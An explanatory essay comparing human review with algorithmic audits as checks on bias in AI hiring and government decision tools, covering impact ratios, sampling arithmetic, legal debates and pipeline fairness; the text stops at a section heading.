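# Human Review or Algorithmic Audits: Which Better Checks Biased AI in Use

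## What human review and algorithmic audits are, and what each can see

Human review and algorithmic audits are two checks on bias in the AI systems that help organisations decide whom to hire, lend to, release or investigate. A system is biased if it systematically disadvantages a group in a way that its members' relevant qualifications or conduct do not justify. In human review, often called human oversight, a person examines a system's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. An algorithmic audit is a structured measurement of how a system treats different groups.

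Suppose a company advertises for an accountant and receives 200 applications. The company is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions. It has bought a screening tool that scores every CV and recommends an interview or a rejection. One applicant, a woman with eight years of experience, scores just below the cut-off. If the company has human review, a recruiter reads her CV alongside the score before the rejection goes out, and either accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The vendor might audit the tool on old applications before selling it, or the company might audit it a year later by comparing its recommendations for all the men and women who applied. The later audit would include this woman's result, but the auditor may never open her file, and she will probably have been rejected months earlier.

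### Forms of human review

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Some of this can happen before a system goes live, but the paper concentrates on running systems because a person can still step in before the output affects anyone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also bases its definition on monitoring and intervening, but adds that the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. A recruiter who spots a bad score but has no authority to change it meets only the first of these requirements.

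The European Commission lists three common forms of human review in presenting its expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person takes part in the system's normal operation, so in the hiring case a recruiter approves or changes every recommendation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains that a "human-on-the-loop" supervises the system and intervenes only when necessary. Here the tool sends out rejections itself while a recruiter watches for problems. With a "human-in-command", the head of recruitment decides what the company may use the tool for, where to set the cut-off and when to switch the tool off, perhaps without reading a single application.

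Whether a deployer has someone approve every output or monitor the tool as it runs depends partly on volume. At ten minutes per application, a recruiter can check 200 applications in about 33 hours. Checking 20,000 at that rate would take one person roughly two working years, so a deployer with that many applications will be tempted to have someone monitor the tool instead.

These forms also give people different things to look at. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows the system across many decisions and retrains or redesigns it. They also add a compliance layer, for officers who enforce rules and contracts. They place the monitoring of fairness between groups under systemic oversight, since it needs data gathered over days or weeks. A head of recruitment who reads monthly interview rates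 for men and women is therefore doing much the same work as an auditor. Human review differs most from an audit when the reviewer sees one file at a time, which is what most people mean by keeping a human in the loop.

### Who audits, with what access, and how much of the decision

Auditing for discrimination is older than AI. Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides from 2026, trace it to activists in the 1940s who visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. Researchers later sent letters and CVs instead of visitors. In the best-known of these studies, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with CVs that differed in the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. Researchers began using the method to test algorithms only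 around 2010.

"Audit" now covers many kinds of review, and the terms for them are inconsistent. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relation to the organisation. Internal auditors work inside it, while external auditors are independent but paid by it. Third-party auditors have no such contract and may be regulators, journalists or non-profits. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use "third party" for someone engaged specifically to carry out an audit, usually to a set standard, and note that by convention investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits. The same consultant's report can therefore be "external" in one paper and "third-party" in another. It is simpler to distinguish internal, commissioned and independent audits from inspections by a regulator, and to ask in each case who paid.

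Who carries out an audit affects how far people believe the result. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), organisations use internal audits to improve a product, check that it complies with outside rules and protect their reputation, but outsiders and the general public do not regard such audits as credible or independent.

What auditors can examine also depends on their access. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) distinguishes auditors who can request any internal information they need from those who have only an ordinary customer's access and must treat the system as a black box. In the hiring case, a black-box auditor could submit invented CVs and record the scores, while an auditor with inside access could examine the training data and the outcomes of real applicants. Journalists and campaigners have little reason to flatter a vendor, but they usually work from outside and so often see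 less of its product. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would require formal access and safeguards against conflicts of interest for any audit of the kind it proposes.

Audits also differ in how much of the decision they cover. A model audit examines only the tool's outputs, while a process audit follows the decision through every stage, including those where people choose. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats "sociotechnical" audits, which examine both a system and its surroundings, as a separate category. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call audits of automated hiring tools in isolation incomplete, because applicants usually pass through several connected tools and human decision-makers before getting a job offer.

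### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

Most hiring audits start from the selection rate, which is the share of a group that a tool or an employer chooses or advances to the next stage. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men.

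A ratio of 0.8 is a conventional threshold in American employment law. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate, so the tool passes. If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the commission itself calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools uses the same kind of ratio but sets no passing threshold.

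One weakness of the ratio is that it ignores sample size. If a tool treated men and women exactly alike and advanced about half of each, the numbers advanced from 100 men and 100 women would still differ by ten or more about 18% of the time by chance. If 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, but chance is no longer a believable explanation. Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not amount to adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may when it is both statistically and practically significant.

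Statistical tests assess whether chance could explain a gap in selection rates, but a gap can have other innocent explanations. One is the mix of applicants. If the company runs a campaign that brings in a hundred newly qualified women for a post that needs five years' experience, the women's selection rate will drop even though the tool treats every CV as it did before. The guidelines mention special recruiting programmes for this reason. Another is that the tool measures something the job requires and one group, on average, has less of it. According to Raghavan and Kim (2026), courts look to statistical tests to decide whether a practice warrants further scrutiny.

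That scrutiny follows a fixed order in American law, set out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) by the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the US government. A practice has a "disparate impact" if it looks neutral but falls harder on one group. The person complaining must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. An impact ratio of 0.7 helps with this step but does not settle the later ones. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

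A tool can still be biased when the ratio between women's and men's selection rates is good. If the women who apply are better qualified on average than the men, a tool that advances 50% of each group is putting the women at a disadvantage, even though the ratio is perfect.

The guidelines may not last. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that they are unconstitutional because they press employers to consider race in order to avoid liability. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission is close to withdrawing the guidelines and has sent its proposal to the White House for review. If they are withdrawn, auditors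 can still calculate impact ratios, but a ratio below 0.8 would carry less official weight.

### Ten files, or a thousand

Suppose the company's tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio of 0.7, and that the men and women who apply are equally qualified, so the whole gap is bias. A recruiter reviews the tool's recommendations on ten men and ten women drawn at random.

On average, five of the men and three or four of the women will have a recommendation to advance, but samples this small vary widely. Call the number of recommended men M and the number of recommended women W. Each follows a binomial distribution, the ordinary rule for counting successes in independent trials, and the chance that the women do at least as well as the men is the sum over every pair of counts in which w is no smaller than m:

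P(W ≥ M) = Σ C(10, m) · 0.5¹⁰ · C(10, w) · 0.35ʷ · 0.65¹⁰⁻ʷ ≈ 0.321

The two groups tie in 14.1% of such samples, and the women come out ahead in another 18.0%. So about a third of the time, a careful recruiter looking at a heavily biased tool sees women doing no worse than men. She sees the men ahead in the other two-thirds, but has little reason to trust that result, because a perfectly even tool that advances half of each group would also show the men ahead in 41% of samples of this size. That even tool would put the women below the four-fifths line in 28% of samples.

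More files make the gap easier to detect, provided somebody counts the results. With 50 men and 50 women, the chance that women do no worse than men falls to about 8%, and with 100 of each it falls to about 2%. With 1,000 of each, the chance is less than one in 100 billion, so for practical purposes an audit of that size cannot miss the gap. The audit could still misjudge the gap's size. In about one in 200 such audits, the measured ratio would reach 0.8 by luck, and an auditor who looked only at the four-fifths rule would pass the tool.

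A recruiter may handle a thousand files in a year, but they reach her one at a time, mixed with other work. Unless she keeps a tally by sex, she has only an impression of how men and women fare. She can tell even less if she opens only the applications that the tool recommends. From 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, she would receive the applications of about 500 men and 350 women. That group is 59% male, but without knowing who applied, she could not tell whether the tool or the applicant pool caused the imbalance.

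An audit can show that the tool advances women at a lower rate than men, but not which of the rejected women should have advanced. At the men's rate, about 150 of the 650 rejected women would have gone forward. The accountant with eight years' experience may be one of them, or her score may have been low for a good reason. A recruiter can form a view on that by reading her file against the job description, without needing a sample, and if she thinks the tool is wrong, she can invite the woman to interview the same afternoon. An audit result changes nobody's application until someone reads it, accepts it, and then moves the cut-off, replaces the tool or reopens the rejections.

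The recruiter's judgement of a file can also be wrong. She may share the tool's preference or have a different one of her own. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and bias. A model audit would not detect this, because it doesn't examine what happens after the tool produces its outputs.

An audit's result can depend on which stages of hiring it covers. Suppose that interviewers meet the 500 men and 350 women and hire 70 of each. A model audit gives women an impact ratio of 0.7, whereas an audit of the whole process gives 1. Under the "bottom line" approach in the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies would usually take no action against any single component of such a process. Yet the women whom the tool wrongly turned away still do not get an interview. If instead the tool were even-handed and the interviewers favoured men, a model audit would not detect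 the bias.

### What "more effective" could mean

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and the EDPS similarly asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. These standards are sensible but too broad for comparing a recruiter's review with an audit, because each check can reduce harm in ways the other cannot. "More effective" could mean at least four things.

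Checking bias could mean detecting that the tool puts women at a disadvantage. By the arithmetic above, the audit does this better, as long as the auditor has enough cases and knows the applicants' sex. Checking bias could also mean correcting it. In the example, success would then mean that the women's selection rate rises from 35% towards 50%, either because recruiters override the right rejections or because someone repairs the tool after reading the audit.

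Prevention is harder to observe. A company that tests a tool and then decides not to buy it has prevented bias without leaving any biased decisions for a researcher to count. The same is true of a vendor that fixes its product because it expects an audit. A recruiter who overrides a wrongful rejection before it goes out both corrects the tool's output and prevents the harm in that case.

The last meaning is redress for a particular person. The accountant wants to know whether someone will look at her application again and whether the decision can change. An audit that finds a ratio of 0.7 may support a complaint or lead a regulator to act, but it cannot show that she was one of the 150. Someone has to review her file to find that out. If the vacancy is already filled, even a reviewer who agrees with her may have no job to offer.

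## Arguments for and against making human review compulsory

A company that voluntarily reviews its tool's rejections can stop when applications pile up. Many lawmakers and philosophers want to make human review compulsory for decisions that seriously affect someone, so that nobody loses a job, a benefit or their liberty because of an automated decision alone. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that banned basing some decisions about people's conduct solely on automated profiling. In December 2023, he thought the right to a human decision was well on its way to becoming a recognised human right. Its supporters give different reasons for it, which do not all call for the same kind of review.

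### A hearing, someone to answer, and the unusual case

One argument for compulsory human review is that institutions owe people a decision by someone who can consider their circumstances. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. He argues that only human judgement can provide it. A screening tool that scores the accountant by how people with similar CVs fared generalises by design. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will, although they concede that people often review algorithmic output badly.

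Tasioulas develops the argument furthest in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024). He begins with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The doctors who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and listen to nobody. Those who treat free citizens question the patient, explain the illness and prescribe only once the patient agrees. Tasioulas likens machine learning to the slaves' doctor, because it finds patterns that work but gives no reasons that a patient, or a litigant, could assess and dispute.

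Tasioulas argues that the reasons given for a decision must also be the ones that produced it. He cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. It was usually right, but snow does not justify calling an animal a wolf. He calls a justification "fool's gold" if someone writes it afterwards and it played no part in the result. By that standard, a recruiter who rejects the accountant because of her low score and then types "insufficient experience" has not given her a reason either.

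Another reason for compulsory review is that somebody should answer for the decision. Defenders of automation reply that somebody always does, because people chose the training data, designed the model and decided to use it. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. In the hiring case, the head of recruitment can answer to all the applicants for where she set the cut-off, but she cannot answer for a decision about the accountant because she never made one. Tasioulas also mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm herself but reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that the judge might make more errors.

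Tasioulas's argument is about AI replacing appeal judges, who already hear both sides and publish their reasons. A recruiter turning down 180 applicants usually does neither, so the argument is somewhat weaker for hiring. He also leaves open how much better outcomes could outweigh the value of an answerable decision-maker. His current research is more ambitious. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* gives the right to a human decision as an example of the new human rights his project is developing.

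Tasioulas cites two legal scholars for the opposing view. Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did, regardless of how the AI produced them. Cass Sunstein stresses how much human decisions vary. In one study of the American asylum system, which assigns applications to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge decided the case.

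The third reason for compulsory review is that a person can catch errors in unusual cases. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. An audit of the same system might have counted Taylor as one false positive among many, and would not have prompted anyone to contact her.

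Huq finds the story troubling but rejects a general right to a human decision. He argues that machine predictions often contain fewer errors overall, and that returning decisions to people can increase the total number of errors while the same groups still bear too many of them. A criminal court may be as baffling as an algorithm to a defendant without legal training. A human decision-maker does not guarantee dignity either, because an official who ranks people in a hurry may humiliate or dislike them, and some people would find an impersonal machine easier to bear. He also thinks the hope of mercy does not justify such a right, since nobody is entitled to mercy.

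Huq, writing about state decisions, would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He would keep machines out of decisions that depend on moral judgement or where nothing measurable tracks what matters, such as those about jobs in which nobody can measure performance well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. His point about indignity is a fair criticism of hurried officials. It weakens the argument from answerability less, because an applicant can demand reasons even from an official who dislikes her.

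### Green's two objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) criticizes compulsory review on different grounds. He collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and vendors' manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven require "meaningful" human input.

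Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. A restriction on solely automated decisions misses most of the controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. Where a system does decide alone, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone to approve the outputs. Giving people discretion does not help much if, as in most of the research Green cites, they follow bad recommendations and override good ones.

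The policies that call for "meaningful" input try to deal with this by asking that reviewers have the authority to disagree, understand the tool, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green replies that many officials already have the authority and use it badly, that explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it. He also points out that none of the policies defines "meaningful".

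Green thinks better design could help somewhat, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the tool's prediction. But he doubts it could solve the problem, for a reason Lisanne Bainbridge gave in a 1983 paper on automation. Agencies buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

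This argument is persuasive where the reviewer and the tool work from the same information, but weaker where the reviewer has information the tool lacks. A recruiter can notice that the software has read eight years' experience as eight months without being the better judge of CVs in general. Green would answer that reviewers tend to give too much weight to whatever the tool emphasises, so they may give too little to the extra information. But he also cites a study of the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

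His second objection is that requiring review legitimizes flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no use for a score that may not change any.

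Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a tool in a city with a large Black population. He draws on the researcher Madeleine Elish, whose term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

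Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes a similar complaint about private companies, which can set up a review department instead of asking whether they should use the technology at all. He adds that if a company employed enough people to review every decision and defend it as their own, it would not need the automation.

Green says his second objection would stand even if reviewers were perfect. Critics of predictive policing, for example, object to the surveillance itself, and a careful reviewer would only make it harder to argue for a ban. But a law can require review and still hold the agency and the vendor liable, so Green's argument is strongest against letting them use review as a defence. Whether reviewers also make the public less vigilant is an empirical question, and he offers telling cases but no measurements.

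More recent writers accept much of his diagnosis. The EDPS paper of 2025 includes the belief that oversight can make up for a system's defects in a list of "flawed assumptions". One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could override them, but managers wanted a high volume and many staff processed them without proper review. The EDPS still treats review as one safeguard among several, but says it works only if reviewers have the means to intervene, the information to judge, the freedom to disagree and the intention to protect the people affected.

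*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default answer in current US policy for AI in government, from the White House's national framework to new state laws. Spatola warns against confusing a human presence with human judgement. He argues that tools that give officials a direct answer save time at first, but that people who get used to them become worse at spotting even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff still notice failures after long exposure to a tool, since a trial in the first week may overstate how well they do.

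### What Green would require instead

Green calls his alternative institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it must justify the choice in writing, and some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and whether open and rigorous tests show that the tool is accurate and fair enough to trust. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is poor, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the tool is good, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In mixed cases, people decide alone unless research shows that the tool helps them.

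An agency that wants people and a tool to work together must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would track overrides and check them for racial disparities. This monitoring is part of a process audit, as described earlier, so his proposal gives measurement a large role in judging human review.

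The public, or an elected body, must then approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and explain how they responded, as they already do when writing regulations.

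Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want the tool and would make it harder for them to blame a caseworker later. But he designed it for government, and it is unclear which public body would approve every private employer's screening software. A council vote could also make a bad tool look legitimate, as he says human review does. And because the plan deals mainly with whether to adopt a tool, a person whom an approved tool treats wrongly would still need a way to challenge the decision.

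### The case for audits, and the trouble with auditors

Some critics of compulsory review would rely mainly on audits. An audit can cover 20,000 applications, which a recruiter would need two years to read. Two recruiters may disagree about one CV, but auditors who use the same records and definitions should get the same impact ratio. A company can publish that ratio, and outsiders can question it. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, describe audits as uniquely helpful in showing how algorithms affect people in practice.

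In a short Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq argues for audits over individual appeals. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's computer system for unemployment claims, MiDAS, labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent. About 85% of those labels were false, so some 34,000 errors had a common source. Huq wants a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to examine the system, because the people who complain are not a representative sample of those it has wronged.

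He also claims that adding human review to an algorithm usually produces more mistakes, and traces the finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. But the essay describes Meehl as comparing statistical tools with clinicians, which is different from having a clinician correct a tool. His Michigan figures do not support the claim either. When people worked with MiDAS, about 44% of fraud findings were false, roughly half the rate of the system alone. The two rates may come from different kinds of case, so they do not prove that the staff helped, but they give little reason to think the staff made things worse.

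The usual objection to audits is that the company under audit pays for them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", the mere appearance of safety. They consider external audits better, but say these need credible standards, which industry-led efforts do not supply. Farley and Lansang (2025) propose audits that the government requires and supervises, with professional auditors working to established standards. They draw on financial auditing, where companies also pay their auditors. The fee matters less if the auditor cannot choose the test and a regulator can punish a false report. A regulator could also appoint the auditor and charge the company.

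Even an honest auditor can make a biased tool look fair by choosing convenient data. Suppose the tool that advances 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women for accountancy posts also screens 200 men and 1,000 women for clerical posts, and advances 80% of each group. Across both types of post, it advances 660 of 1,200 men, or 55%, and 1,150 of 2,000 women, or 57.5%. Women now appear to do slightly better than men, although the tool still advances only 35% of the women who apply for accountancy posts, compared with 50% of the men.

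Whether a tool appears biased also depends on the measure used. A fraud detector might examine 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups. In group A, 200 claims are fraudulent, and the tool flags 200, of which 160 are real frauds. In group B, 100 are fraudulent, and it flags 100, of which 80 are real. A vendor can truthfully report that, in both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the tool catches 80% of the fraud. But it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest people in group A, or 5%, and 20 of the 900 in group B, or 2.2%. An honest claimant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

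Huq notes research on bail algorithms showing that when a tool equalises one common measure of false positives between groups, another becomes unequal. Taking more care cannot remove this conflict. The best available response is for a regulator to set the measures and groupings in advance and require results for each type of job. That takes the choice away from the vendor, but the regulator must then decide which kind of unfairness counts most, and a vendor may tune its product to that measure alone.

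A company can also advertise that it passed an audit. Much of what Green says about human review applies here too. An audit that misses the bias may do more harm than no audit, because it reassures people. Publishing the selection rates, the sample and the parts of the process that the auditor left out would make a misleading pass easier to expose. Outsiders are the most likely to expose one, and *Outsider Oversight* argues that policy on algorithmic audits has neglected what other fields know about helping third parties take part. Human review has no equivalent safeguard unless someone records and publishes what the reviewers do.

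### Whether bad reviewing defeats the right to review

If Green is right about reviewers' performance, the claim that review catches errors is much weaker. But people could still deserve an answerable decision-maker, which Tasioulas thinks has value even when the decision is wrong. Similarly, few people conclude from courts' mistakes that defendants have no right to a trial.

Evidence about reviewers' time, authority and attention still matters to the rights argument because it shows whether an institution is respecting the right, whatever its error rate. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on a file, or whose manager forbids overrides, has not given the applicant a hearing and cannot honestly answer for the result. Supporters of the right should want this evidence collected, and should not be satisfied with a law that only requires somebody to be present.

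Accuracy matters again when human review harms other people. If reviewers try to hear each applicant but consistently give men the benefit of the doubt, the procedure disadvantages women. Such a case is the hardest for a check on bias, and Tasioulas's argument provides no way to weigh a decision that someone must answer for against an unbiased one.

### Every case, or only on appeal

Shany notes that laws frame the right as a ban on certain automated decisions, a chance to opt out of them, or a right of appeal. Which form works best depends on the purpose of the right. If the aim is a hearing, an appeal may serve it better than routine review, because the accountant can explain what her CV left out, while a recruiter who checks every file in advance doesn't hear from the applicants. If the aim is to have someone take responsibility for each decision, a person has to make each one. Unusual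 cases are harder to provide for. Sending only those to a reviewer would save time, but the EDPS warns that systems often fail to detect when a case is beyond them.

Reviewing only appealed decisions takes less time than reviewing every application. If 2% of 20,000 applicants appealed and each appeal took an hour, the company would need 400 hours, compared with more than 3,300 to read every file. The reviewer would also need the right material. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, found that few submissions considered whether procedures designed to correct human errors would suit algorithmic ones. For instance, it is unclear whether a reviewer should see the information that the tool used.

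Appeals are a weak check on bias, though, even when the reviewer is perfect. In the example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the tool wrongly rejects 150 women. If one in ten of them appeals and the reviewer corrects every error, 15 more women advance. This raises the women's selection rate from 35% to 36.5% and the impact ratio from 0.7 to 0.73. A third of the wrongly rejected women would have to appeal for the ratio to reach 0.8. Each woman sees only her own rejection and cannot tell from it whether the tool was biased.

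The people who appeal may not be those who most need to. Green observes that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that the process can be slow. In the Psyche essay, Huq adds that wealthier families are better able to challenge a predicted exam grade, even one that was correctly low, so appeals can widen the gap they were meant to close.

A company could avoid this by reopening decisions without waiting for complaints. If an audit found a ratio of 0.7, recruiters could reread the files of all 1,150 rejected men and women, which would take about 190 hours at ten minutes per file. Applicants would get a second reading without having to suspect unfair treatment or know how to object.

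## The argument that bias lies in the system and not in the model

Asking recruiters to reread rejected files helps women only if the recruiters treat men and women alike. If they do not, a company could repair its screening tool, reopen every doubtful decision and still hire unfairly. Some researchers argue from cases like this that the fairness of a decision depends on who applies, what the tool is designed to predict, where the employer sets the cut-off, how staff use the output and what happens next. The model is only one part of this, so a better model may not lead to fairer decisions. These researchers accept that models can be biased, but they deny that anyone can tell from the model alone whether the decisions are fair.

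In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues sort bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from an institution's ordinary rules and habits and does not require anyone to be prejudiced. If an accountancy firm recruits through a professional network that has few women, few women will apply, however the firm's hiring tool scores them. Statistical bias comes from errors such as unrepresentative training data. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use, including when they read a tool's output. The NIST team thinks efforts to fix AI bias have concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked institutions and people.

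The choice of what to predict can also introduce bias. A tool that predicts whom managers would have hired in the past learns their preferences. A widely used US health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.

### A tool that passes and a process that fails

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to the company. Its tool advances 500 of each, so the impact ratio is 1.0 and the tool passes a model audit. Recruiters then read those 1,000 applications and shortlist 40% of the men and 28% of the women, or 200 men and 140 women. The selection rates among all applicants are therefore 20% and 14%, and the impact ratio is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.7. The process as a whole falls below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, even though the tool advanced men and women at the same rate.

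If the men and women the tool advanced are also equally qualified, the recruiters caused the whole gap. The vendor could offset it only by making the tool favor women, advancing about 714 for every 500 men, and the tool would then fail a model audit.

Each group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each stage, so the ratios between groups also multiply. If the ratio is 1.0 at one stage and 0.7 at the other, the overall ratio is 0.7. Small gaps can therefore combine into a large one. Two stages with ratios of 0.85 both pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio of 0.72 fails it.

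*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for qualified applicants, provided both stages are judged by how they treat people who could do the job. Real screening may not meet this condition. Someone with the right skills may have a poor CV because nobody showed her how to write one. A tool that treats all good CVs alike may still reject capable people from her group more often.

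Multiplying the ratios also works only if the auditor measures the later stage on the people who reach it, and even then the averages can hide how those people compete. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer in each team. It could hire men and women at equal rates but place almost every woman alongside a more qualified man. Few women would then be promoted, although each step looks fair by itself. The company might even mean well, for instance if it chose the teams so that every woman had a mentor. Dwork and colleagues show that two stages are enough to make the unfairness arbitrarily large, and that simple auditing can miss it.

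The cut-off score can matter as much as the recruiters. Suppose three employers buy the same tool, and each receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The scores are distributed the same way at all three employers, and the men's scores vary more widely than the women's.

| Cut-off score | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 | 900 | 0.89, men lower |
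| 60 | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 150 | 90 | 0.6, women lower |

An audit at the employer that uses a cutoff of 60 would find no gap. The employer that uses a cutoff of 80, perhaps because it has few vacancies, would advance women at three-fifths of the men's rate with the same model. If women who score in the seventies do the job as well as men who score in the eighties, the tool is biased at the second employer.

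The same problem arises in courts. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) imagine a vendor who guarantees that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if courts use the recommended thresholds for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows the tool only some of the time in effect moves the thresholds, which weakens the guarantee. If she departs from the tool more readily for some kinds of defendant than for others, the guarantee may be worthless.

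### The five abstraction traps

Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap, which means modelling only part of the system that has to be fair. They trace it to abstraction, the computer science habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out its surroundings. In their view, fairness is a property of hiring or criminal justice as a whole, so calling a tool fair by itself is a category error. They describe four other traps with the same origin.

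The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it was not designed for. Programmers value code that works anywhere, but concerns about fairness can differ even between two courts.

The formalism trap is to treat fairness as a formula. If a CV screen wrongly advances someone, the employer loses a little time on an interview, whereas a wrongful rejection ends the application. In criminal justice, the more serious error may be the false positive that keeps someone locked up. No formula can determine which error matters more. Selbst and colleagues also object to treating the four-fifths rule as the definition of disparate impact, since it is only the first step in a legal procedure.

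The ripple effect trap is the mistake of overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. A judge may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion on her work. Because the score measures how dangerous someone is, judges may also come to give less weight in sentencing to rehabilitation and other aims that have not been quantified.

Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. One way to avoid it is to require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, as Green demands.

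The paper argues from examples and does not measure how often designers fall into these traps. Later audits have supplied some evidence. In *Applied and Filtered*, for example, Galdón-Clavell (2026) studied a Barcelona employment agency and found that near-equal overall results for men and women hid gaps at particular stages.

### Taking sex out of the inputs

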